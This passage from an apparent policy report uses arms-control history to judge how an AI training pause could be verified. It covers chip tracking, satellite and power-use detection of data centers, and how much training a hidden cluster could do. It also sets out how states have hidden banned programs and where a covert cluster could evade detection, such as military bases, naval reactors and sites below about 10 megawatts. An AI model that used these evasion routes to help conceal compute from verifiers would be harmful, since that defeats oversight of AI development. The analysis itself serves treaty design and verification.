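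Soviet officials also dismissed evidence that the American program had ended. A delegation that toured former American weapons laboratories in 1972 complained that the visit was superficial. Those who believed the United States was cheating assumed that the work had moved to universities and private companies. When a Soviet team saw derelict bunkers and filling lines in Arkansas in December 1991, Moscow claimed that the United States had mothballed its weapons capability. Alibek, who was on that team, later wrote that the trip had convinced him the American program was dead. Showing a rival an idle data center would have the same problem, since a suspicious general could suppose that the training was happening somewhere else.

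### Germany, Iraq and the Novichok agents

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having military aircraft, tanks or poison gas. From 1922, the German army evaded the ban by working in the Soviet Union, which was not a party to the treaty and where Allied inspectors had no right to go. The Junkers company built aircraft near Moscow. The army later ran a flying school at Lipetsk, a tank school near Kazan and, with the Red Army, a gas-testing site on the Volga.

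The aircraft maker Junkers lost money on its factory near Moscow, quarreled with the German Defense Ministry and sent German legislators a memorandum about the dispute. In December 1926, the *Manchester Guardian* published the story, a Social Democrat denounced the secret military cooperation with the Soviet Union in parliament, and the government fell. The exposure had little effect on the program. Allied inspectors left Germany the next month as planned, and the German military schools in the Soviet Union stayed open until 1933.

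Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted regular IAEA inspections. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government began enriching uranium in secret. The inspectors checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and had no practical means of searching for anything else. At the main research center, Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in buildings near the ones the inspectors visited. One of their methods used giant magnets, a technique the United States had abandoned after the Second World War, so few Western analysts were looking for it.

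During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed one of the enrichment plants without knowing what it was. Iraq's defeat gave inspectors much wider powers, and an Iraqi defector told Western officials about the magnets. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the program within weeks.

The Novichok case differs because an insider disclosed the program before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. Soviet chemists had been developing these nerve agents since the early 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked at the responsible institute, described the program in a Moscow newspaper in 1992 and was jailed for it. Russia joined the convention in 1997 and declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, but no Novichoks. In September 2017, the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared.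 Less than six months later, the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter nearly died of Novichok poisoning in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the substance but did not confirm its origin. Britain blamed Russia, which denies having had such a program.

### How long detection took

Each lag in the table starts in the year the program first violated a treaty in force. For the two Russian programs, that was long after the research began. The dates of first suspicion are approximate.

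| Program | In breach from | Size | First outside suspicion | Confirmation | Main source of exposure | Lag to confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament in the Soviet Union | 1922 | An aircraft factory, two schools and a gas-testing site | 1922 | 1926 | A contractor's memorandum, then the press and parliament | 4 years |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 1982 | Roughly 7,000 staff | Late 1980s | 1991 | A defector and postwar inspections | 9 years |
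| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 35,000 to 70,000 staff | 1975 | 1992 | Defectors, then Yeltsin | 17 years |
| Russian Novichok agents | 1997 | Small quantities, according to Britain | 1992, before the treaty applied | 2018 | An insider, then samples from victims | 21 years |

The average lag is 12.75 years. The Novichok figure is the least certain, because Britain's evidence of production covers only the decade before the poisoning. If Russia had no such agents in 1997 and made them later, that lag might be half as long.

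In most of these cases, outsiders suspected something early but took years to confirm it, and routine inspections exposed none of the four programs. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* says that the United States had monitored the Soviet program for decades, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge that American intelligence on it in the 1970s was meager and often dubious.

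A list like this has selection bias because it can include only programs that somebody found. Suppose that every secret program had a 5 percent chance of exposure each year. The average program would then stay secret for 20 years. But a historian who looked 20 years after the programs began would know of only 64 percent of them, and those would have stayed secret for an average of just under nine years. The historian would underestimate the true average by more than half because the programs that were still secret would be missing.

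Other omissions would make detection look slower than it is. Governments may have caught some small violations early and settled them quietly, and historians write more about large programs that lasted for decades. The exposures in the table also depended on unusual events, such as the weakening of Soviet rule and Iraq's military defeat. The four cases show that long concealment is possible, but they can't be used to estimate the odds that a new program would stay hidden.

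A pause on AI training would need far faster detection. If compute needs kept falling threefold each year, a program concealed for four years, the shortest lag in the table, would need only 1/81 as much compute at the end as at the start.

### Iraq in 2003

Western governments missed Iraq's program before 1991 and made the opposite mistake twelve years later. American intelligence agencies concluded in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. UN inspectors returned that November, carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months, and found no active program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Their own survey team later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991, and had abandoned its biological program by the mid-1990s.

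Iraq's history made the suspicion reasonable. Kelly, who also served as an inspector in Iraq, notes that Iraq, like the Soviet Union, had denied everything until a defector gave a credible account. Iraq had also destroyed many of its weapons secretly and without proper records, so it could not prove they were gone. But a presidential commission found in 2005 that American analysts had treated the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well. They also trusted an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented an account of mobile germ laboratories.

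A search that finds nothing should lower suspicion by an amount that depends on how good the search was. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a country has a secret program, and that an inspection would find such a program half the time. One inspection that finds nothing should lower the estimate to 67 percent, and three independent ones should lower it to 33 percent. If the analyst assumes that the country can fool any inspector, the estimate stays at 80 percent however many inspections find nothing. Parties to an AI agreement should therefore settle in advance how likely each kind of inspection is to find a violation, before a dispute gives them a reason to exaggerate or dismiss the result.

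### Which conditions for concealment apply to AI

A secret AI program would be even easier to disguise as civilian work than Biopreparat was. Soviet officials had to explain why a drug institute needed chambers for testing germ aerosols. A data center that trains a forbidden model can contain the same chips as one that runs office software, and its owner may be a real company with civilian customers. The disguise would be less effective if inspectors could monitor what the chips were doing.

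A small AI program would be easier to hide than a large one. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a thousand H100s could reach their 10^24 FLOP limit in about twelve days, and a thousand chips fit in an ordinary building. A state that wanted to surpass the best existing models might need a hundred thousand chips and as much electricity as a small city uses. A facility of that size would be far harder to hide than a fermenter. Research on better training methods needs fewer chips and could leave almost no physical trace, like much of the Soviet laboratory work.

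Of these conditions, negotiators can do the most about the lack of inspections. The Soviet program had no inspections until 1991, and inspections in Iraq covered only what it chose to declare. Germany's example suggests another gap, since a member of an AI treaty could train its model in a country that had not joined.

Compartmentation would be harder in some respects. An engineer on a frontier training run could hardly mistake it for routine work, and few people have the necessary skills, so others in the field might notice if dozens of them disappeared from public view. A state could still tell its engineers that the work was authorized or that the rival was cheating, as the KGB did. It would also need far fewer people than Biopreparat, and fewer still if AI systems took over more of the research. Insiders helped expose all four programs in the table, but a program with a hundred employees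 would have fewer potential defectors than one with 35,000, and the AI systems doing the rest of the work would be unlikely to defect.

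## How inspectors gained access to military sites

From 1988, the Soviet government let American inspectors live beside one of its missile factories, though it never let foreign inspectors into its main military germ laboratories. Rival powers have since admitted each other's inspectors to many military sites, usually after agreeing on something the inspectors could count or test without learning much else.

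### Missile factory gates under the INF Treaty

In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991. Earlier agreements had covered missiles in fixed silos, which each side could count with its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. The INF missiles rode on trucks that could move at night, so satellites were not enough to count them.

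Each side therefore chose one factory on the other's territory and watched its gates around the clock. The first Soviet team, 22 men under a colonel, reached the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, on July 2, 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. The team eventually grew to 30. Lifflander's *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (2012) explains that the inspectors checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile. The Americans did the same at Votkinsk, a Soviet plant near the Urals that had been closed to foreigners.

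Votkinsk was the harder case because it also assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The Americans installed an X-ray machine that scanned only part of each missile container, enough to distinguish the two types without showing how the SS-25 worked. In March 1990, Soviet officials drove several missiles out unscanned during a dispute about the machine, and the two governments then agreed on procedures for using it. A joint commission in Geneva handled such disputes.

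By one count, made while inspections under the INF Treaty were still under way, the Americans had carried out 452 inspections, in addition to their permanent monitoring at Votkinsk, and the Soviet side had sent 270 inspection teams. Some inspections took place at missile bases in allied countries, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that these required the host countries' consent. Inspecting data centers that American companies run abroad would also require the host countries' consent.

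The ban made the inspectors' task simple, since a single SS-20 at the gate would have been a violation. American negotiators knew that inspectors at one factory could not rule out a secret production line elsewhere. The gate monitoring ended on schedule in 2001, years before the dispute over a new Russian missile that led the United States to leave the treaty in 2019.

### Counting warheads under New START

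New START, in force from February 2011, let the United States and Russia each keep up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors therefore had to confirm how many weapons each side had deployed, which is harder than checking for a banned weapon.

The two governments exchanged full lists of their forces twice a year, including how many warheads each missile carried. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, and each side notified the other when one moved. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch for it.

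Russia and the United States could then each check the other's lists with 18 short-notice inspections a year. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the ten inspections at operational bases. The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts showed them its front end. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their shape, but the inspectors had to be able to count them. If the list gave three warheads and the inspectors counted four, the host country had a violation to explain. The other eight inspections were at sites with only non-deployed equipment. The rules were detailed, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions one that allowed inspectors "two rolls of adhesive tape."

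The treaty did not count warheads that inspectors could not easily see, such as those in storage. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so the negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, although some could carry 16 to 20.

By February 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). All the inspections took place before March 2020, when both governments halted them because of the pandemic. The quotas allowed 324 inspections from 2011 through 2019, so the two sides used nearly all of them.

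The United States asked to resume New START inspections in August 2022. Russia immediately exempted all its sites, arguing that Western travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. The United States denied this and in January 2023 declared Russia in violation of the treaty. On February 21, President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications in stages.

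Russia's last declaration, from September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The US government later judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024. Inspections might have helped to settle the question. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for another year without verification. The US government did not formally reply, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, almost six years after the last inspection.

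### Challenge inspections and managed access

Inspections under INF and New START took place at sites the inspected state had declared or agreed to open. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) can take place at any site, and the accused state has no right to refuse them. According to *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council, or at least 31 of its 41 members, vote to stop it.

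Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host state may use managed access, a set of rules that lets it protect secrets while inspectors answer an agreed question. Suppose an air base is suspected of hiding nerve agent. The host may cover radar equipment, lock away papers, switch off computers and limit the chemical analysis to substances relevant to the treaty. It may also ask inspectors to choose a sample of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it has "the right and the obligation" to make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying, according to the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. If it closes a room, it must offer another way to resolve the suspicion.

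Under the rules described in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the host gets at least 12 hours' warning before the inspection team lands and may take up to 108 more hours to let the team into the site. During that time, the host must record vehicles leaving the site. These rules may be good enough for drums of nerve agent, which are heavy and leave traces, but they would do little to stop someone from deleting a file during those five days.

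No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention. Governments have several reasons to hold back:

- A request is a public accusation, and an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and help clear the accused.
- To choose the right building, the accuser may have to reveal what its spies know.
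- The accused state could respond by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's own military sites.
- Milder procedures are available. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, lists responses ranging from informal clarification to technical assistance, which is what Britain requested after the Salisbury poisoning.

The longer states go without requesting a challenge inspection, the more hostile a request will seem. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing suspected chemical weapons sites. They would have had to wait several days and accept a finding they could not control. An AI treaty could make inspections seem less hostile by giving each party a yearly quota that it was expected to use, as New START did.

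The convention's inspectors have done better with weapons that states admitted having. They monitored the destruction of all the declared stockpiles, which ended on July 7, 2023, eleven years after the final deadline, when American workers in Kentucky destroyed the last sarin rocket. Giving inspectors access did the owners little harm, because they had few secrets left to protect about the old shells they were destroying. The monitoring did not cover weapons that states did not declare, such as Russia's Novichok agents. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but the treaty's investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine again.

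### The failed inspection protocol for biological weapons

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six and a half years negotiating a similar system. By July 2001, they had a compromise text under which states would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, and inspectors would visit some of them at random. A state could also ask for an investigation of a suspicious site or disease outbreak. More than 50 of the roughly 55 governments taking part supported the text as a basis for agreement.

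On July 25, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said no amendment would help. His speech, printed in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), gave these main reasons:

- Thousands or tens of thousands of American sites could be relevant, so no list would be complete.
- Even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give accurate or complete information, because almost any sizable biological facility can be turned to weapons work.
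- Visits would endanger the secrets of drug companies and of the American biodefense program, the largest that any participant had described.
- Some countries wanted to use the protocol to weaken controls on exports of biological equipment.

Supporters answered all of these objections. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) replied that the text covered only the most relevant sites, of which surveys had found 30 to 50 in Canada, about 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries together. They also thought Mahley was comparing the protocol with perfect verification, when the real alternative was a treaty with no inspections.

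Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction*, blamed much of the text's weakness on the United States, which had insisted on exempting many biodefense sites and on banning sampling during routine visits. Other countries had held twelve trial visits and concluded that hosts could protect confidential information. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that experience with chemical inspections supported the same conclusion. Rosenberg also noted that the text contained only guidelines on exports. She cited Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, who thought random visits would deter a state from hiding weapons work in a declared commercial plant and force it to risk using a clandestine one.

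The critics were right about the secrets and the length of the list, but Mahley's argument about detection had merit. Pearson and his colleagues estimated that there would be about 2,500 declared sites worldwide and that inspectors would visit 3.6 percent of them a year, or an average site once in 28 years. Visits to Soviet laboratories in the early 1990s had raised strong suspicions but produced no proof, even with a defector's help.

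Mahley's speech came six weeks before the *New York Times* disclosed the replica germ bomb and the secret germ factory in Nevada. An article published by the Arms Control Association soon afterwards argued that Washington had rejected the protocol partly to keep such projects from international scrutiny. Mahley had indeed complained that declarations covering all biodefense work would put sensitive information at risk. The talks might have failed anyway, since China, Iran, Pakistan and others also had serious objections, but after the American speech those objections were never tested.

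### The trade-off between transparency and security

Two rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to limit their arms, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere. They think states refuse because those inspections would also show a rival which targets to attack.

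In their model, an agreement that relies on inspections has to meet two conditions:

1. **Transparency.** The chance of detecting a violation must be high enough that cheating does not pay.
2. **Security.** The inspecting state must not learn so much that it would do better to break the agreement and attack, or to start an arms race with its new advantage.

If satellites and spies already detect enough, the parties need no inspections and the second condition doesn't arise.

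A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the conditions can conflict. Suppose Norland would gain 100 by cheating undetected and lose 50 if Sudland caught it. If *p* is the chance of detection, Norland has no incentive to cheat when 50*p* is at least 100(1 − *p*), or when *p* is at least 67 percent. Suppose also that Sudland would lose 60 by breaking the agreement, and that complete access to Norland's bases would reveal secrets worth *V* to Sudland. If access that gives a detection chance of *p* reveals secrets worth *pV*, Sudland stays in the agreement only while *pV* is no more than 60.

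| Value of the secrets (*V*) | Detection needed | Highest safe detection | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 67% | 75% | Yes, between 67% and 75% |
| 120 | 67% | 50% | No |
| 50 | 67% | 100% | Yes |

The agreement in the middle row could hold if better satellites detected 67 percent of violations from outside, or if an inspection method that exposed fewer secrets lowered *V*. But if a government valued undetected cheating at 1,000, as it might value a decisive lead in AI, detection would have to reach 95 percent, and even the agreement in the top row would fail.

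The INF Treaty fits the theory well. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere." The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories either. Agreement became possible once the proposal was narrowed to inspections at one factory gate per side and a sensor with a narrow purpose. Gorbachev's government had also decided that the Soviet military was exaggerating the danger of inspections. In a later book about this kind of domestic change, Vaynman argues that new leadership can make rivals willing to try an agreement.

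The model also fits New START's use of covers on warheads, and it partly explains the treaty's suspension. When Putin announced the suspension, he objected that Americans wanted to inspect Russian bases while the West was helping Ukraine to attack them. Ukrainian drones had struck two bomber bases in December 2022. In the model's terms, the war had made what inspectors might learn more valuable. The explanation is only partial because Putin also clearly wanted to punish Washington for arming Ukraine, and Russia still offered to respect the treaty's limits.

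Mahley described the biological protocol in almost the same terms as the model when he said that "an appropriate balance cannot be struck" between its usefulness and its risks. His statement also shows a weakness in the theory, which depends on how severe governments believe the trade-off to be. An official who dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always say that it threatens secrets. Coe and Vaynman try to guard against this by using internal records as well as public statements.

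In captured recordings, Saddam Hussein and his officials worry that inspections will endanger Iraq's regime. The security office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore obstructed visits to palaces and security offices even after it had ended its weapons programs, and Washington took the obstruction as proof that the programs continued. During an AI pause, a military that keeps foreign inspectors out of a data center may likewise have nothing forbidden inside.

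The theory explains less about challenge inspections. The convention's members had formally settled the trade-off through managed access. They avoid using the procedure mainly because of the political harm to the accuser, which the model leaves out.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) extends the argument to technology with civilian uses. Inspections must be more intrusive when military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, and they expose more when the technology is spread throughout the armed forces and the economy. Agreements are least likely when both are true, as they largely are for AI chips.

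### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Under future nuclear treaties, inspectors may have to count warheads in storage or confirm that a state has dismantled them. They would then need to know whether an object in a sealed container is a real warhead. They could tell from the radiation it emits, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the warhead's design. Scientists have therefore developed information barriers, which are devices or procedures that give inspectors an agreed result without the secret data behind it. In the simplest kind, a detector and a computer sit inside a closed box, and inspectors see only a green or a red light.

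The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked together from 1996 to 2002 on ways to inspect weapon material without revealing secret design details. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a system that measured a real plutonium weapon component. It displayed only whether the component passed six tests, such as containing more than a set mass of plutonium. Russian scientists demonstrated a similar device at Sarov in 2009. The same year, Britain and Norway rehearsed a whole dismantling with a mock bomb. Norway played the nuclear power and Britain the inspector. A device the two countries had designed together checked for radioactive cobalt, which stood in for plutonium, while hiding the detailed measurements.

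These trials showed that the measurements work and that rivals can design the equipment together. They also showed that any suitable lump of plutonium could pass a test for general properties, so a state could keep a warhead and present a lump instead. Uranium weapons are even harder to verify, because highly enriched uranium emits little radiation that gets through a container.

In 2014, physicists at Princeton proposed another approach, which compares each object with a warhead already known to be real by sending neutrons through both. Suppose a real warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector and 700 reach another. The host secretly loads the detectors beforehand with counts of 700 and 300, so that each ends at 1,000. If the object matches the warhead, inspectors see only 1,000 on every detector. A different object would produce other totals. The inspectors decide at random which loaded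 set goes with which object, so the host can't adjust the counts to suit a fake. In 2016, the group showed that the method could tell apart arrangements of metal cubes. No treaty inspection has used it, and it requires a genuine warhead for comparison. Inspectors might get one by picking a missile at random at an operational base, but they would then have to keep track of the warhead all the way to the measuring room.

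The hardest unsolved problem is trust in the device. The host has to be sure that it does not store or transmit secrets, and the inspectors have to be sure that it is not rigged to show green whatever the container holds. Whoever builds it could have tampered with it. One remedy is to make several copies and let the inspectors take some home to dismantle, but the copy that has measured a real warhead can never leave the site. Another is to keep the electronics simple enough to check. Princeton researchers built such a device around a 1975 processor of the kind used in the Apple II, because nobody at the time would have thought to sabotage it for a warhead inspection decades later. That processor has only a few thousand transistors, while an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion.

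## Finding undeclared AI data centers and secret AI research

Inspectors can use an information barrier only at a site they know about. A state that broke an AI pause in secret would leave its data center off its declaration, so the other parties would have to find it first. They could search for the hardware by tracking chips, construction and electricity use. They could also look for insiders willing to talk, although there may soon be fewer of them if AI systems do much of the work that now takes people.

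### Following chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten split hardware verification into three problems: preventing the misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, keeping new chips from going missing, and finding hidden chips that already exist. Tracking new chips well makes it much easier to search for hidden ones. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, verifiers need to look only for chips made before the agreement, and that stock cannot grow.

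New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of fabrication plants at fewer than twenty. An AI chip goes from a fabrication plant to testing, then to packaging, where machines join the processor to its memory, and finally to a data center. Verifiers would record it at every stage. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any plant that verifiers could not track. They think nobody could secretly build a plant for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex. If tracking failed, governments could stop all production by closing a small number of plants.

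Verifiers would also need to know that chips stay where they were delivered. Inspectors could count the chips in each data center and install cameras. Alternatively, each chip could report its location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore think this method probably requires more secure chips than those now in use.

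For older chips, verifiers would depend on sales and ownership records. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes the group's three public databases, which estimate how many AI chips exist, who owns them and, for five of the largest developers, who uses them. Koopmanschap and Barten used the ownership data, which covered 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to a particular company. Another 1.12 million were in China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these remaining chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

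The largest hidden cluster could have at most roughly a million chips, and probably has far fewer, since the missing chips are unlikely to have a single owner. But verifiers would need to account for nearly all of the world's chips to rule out a dangerous cluster. A cluster of 100,000 chips would be only half a percent of the world's stock, so they would need to account for 99.5 percent of all chips to exclude it. To exclude a cluster of 10,000 chips, they would need to account for 99.95 percent.

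Ownership records also don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI had located only 15 percent of them in specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. A treaty body could locate more if it had the right to see sales ledgers, shipping documents and payments. Scher and colleagues particularly value intelligence on whether state projects are getting chips through unofficial channels, since those chips would never appear in the ledgers.

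### What satellites and electricity records show

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. The equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, so it is often the best sign of what a building contains. Koopmanschap and Barten compared clusters of several sizes with ordinary American buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
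|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rarely on a building this small |

A data center for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts.

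That limit comes from a single analysis. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This does not establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies have better images and may be able to find smaller sites.

Recognizing a known data center is also easier than finding an unknown one among millions of buildings. Suppose a country has a million large buildings, one of which hides a forbidden cluster, and a program wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Analysts would have about 10,000 false leads. If checking electricity records independently ruled out 99 percent of those, about 100 would remain, few enough for agents or inspectors to examine. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining methods.

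The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also concludes from two case studies that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. In April 2025, the builders of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. Satellite images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was still nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for 15.

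Images can also roughly indicate a site's size. Epoch AI used the cooling equipment at Colossus to estimate a capacity of 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. Outsiders can make such estimates for sites in China too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer, so one pass over all of China would cost at least $140 million. That would be a modest expense for a government serious about a treaty, and the large powers have their own satellites.

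Infrared satellites measure heat, which can help show whether a building is in use. Landsat 8's thermal pixels are 100 meters wide, too coarse for most single buildings, but the commercial satellite HotSat-2 has a resolution of 3.5 meters. Heat alone would not distinguish a data center from a factory.

Electricity use can narrow the search because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But so do aluminum smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, and the US government has counted 137 of these mines in the United States. One estimate puts the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. For data centers above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. The electricity records belong to utilities, so inspectors would need the state's cooperation to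 get them, even if that state was hiding a data center. A site with its own generators might not appear in the records at all.

Other sensors would help mainly after a site had come under suspicion. Seismic and acoustic instruments can detect the vibration of pumps and fans, even those underground, but only from nearby. Intercepting communications would reveal little about a training run, because the heavy traffic between its chips stays inside the building.

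Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt limit is for facilities that nobody is trying to hide. They would not rule out an undiscovered site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state were trying to hide it, though they think this would be difficult at the upper end of that range.

### How much a hidden cluster could train

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. In practice, a training run might achieve 40 percent of that, so 10,000 H100-equivalents would perform

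10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day.

Scher and colleagues assumed a faster rate than this for their draft treaty, which implies lower-precision arithmetic. At the same efficiency, a cluster of 100,000 chips would perform 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day.

Developers rarely publish the training compute of current frontier models, but some figures are available. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

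| Amount of training | FLOP | Time with 10,000 H100-equivalents | Time with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring starts in Scher and colleagues' draft | 10^22 | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Prohibition starts in the same draft | 10^24 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| Upper bound for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 9.5 months | 4 weeks |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 years | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, and the limit in *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 8 years | 9.5 months |

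The smaller cluster could violate the strictest draft in three days, but the resulting model would be weaker than many already available to download. A cluster right at the limit of satellite detection is more worrying, because in 9.5 months it could perform as much training as went into most of the year's Claude models. The state running it would still need methods as good as Anthropic's, and McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors. A state without those methods would have to discover or steal them.

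The larger cluster could do the same work in a month and match the largest known training run in less than a year. It would also be much easier to find. Published estimates of its electricity use range from about 100 to 150 megawatts, depending on the allowance for networking and cooling. At 130 megawatts, it would use more electricity than 100,000 American homes and 13 times the amount at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

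Over time, both clusters would become more dangerous without using more electricity. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in two years, which the smaller cluster could perform in a month. Scher and Thiergart add that each year chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt as the year before, so a site with new chips could do more with the same 10 megawatts. A pause that also restricted chip design and efficiency research would slow both trends.

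In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post cites Plan A, a proposal to let researchers publish new algorithms on the assumption that verifiers were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another user replied that McCandlish was talking about most of the models, so the company's largest ones may well have used more compute. That is a fair correction, but a government that wanted a powerful model in secret wouldn't necessarily need the largest one. McCandlish wants regulation to consider capabilities and the pace of research as well as compute, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June.

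### Military bases and the seabed

Military sites pose a different problem, because verifiers can often see a base but cannot tell what it is for, as at Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk. Many bases already have guards, closed airspace, underground rooms and their own power supply, and a new building there attracts less attention than it would in a field.

Some armed forces also have power sources that don't appear in any utility's records. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. One or two of the larger ones could supply the 130 megawatts that 100,000 chips need. They think it would be hard but feasible for a state to set up hundreds of megawatts of generating capacity in secret.

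Outsiders can easily read too much into a closed base. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, the Atlantic Council analyst Joe Webster speculates that Beijing Military City, a vast command complex under construction, could be cover for a secret data center. He concedes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and adds that China would try to conceal any evidence if it had such a program. That is true, but the same reasoning would make every closed base in the world suspect, and American analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq's weapons programs in 2002.

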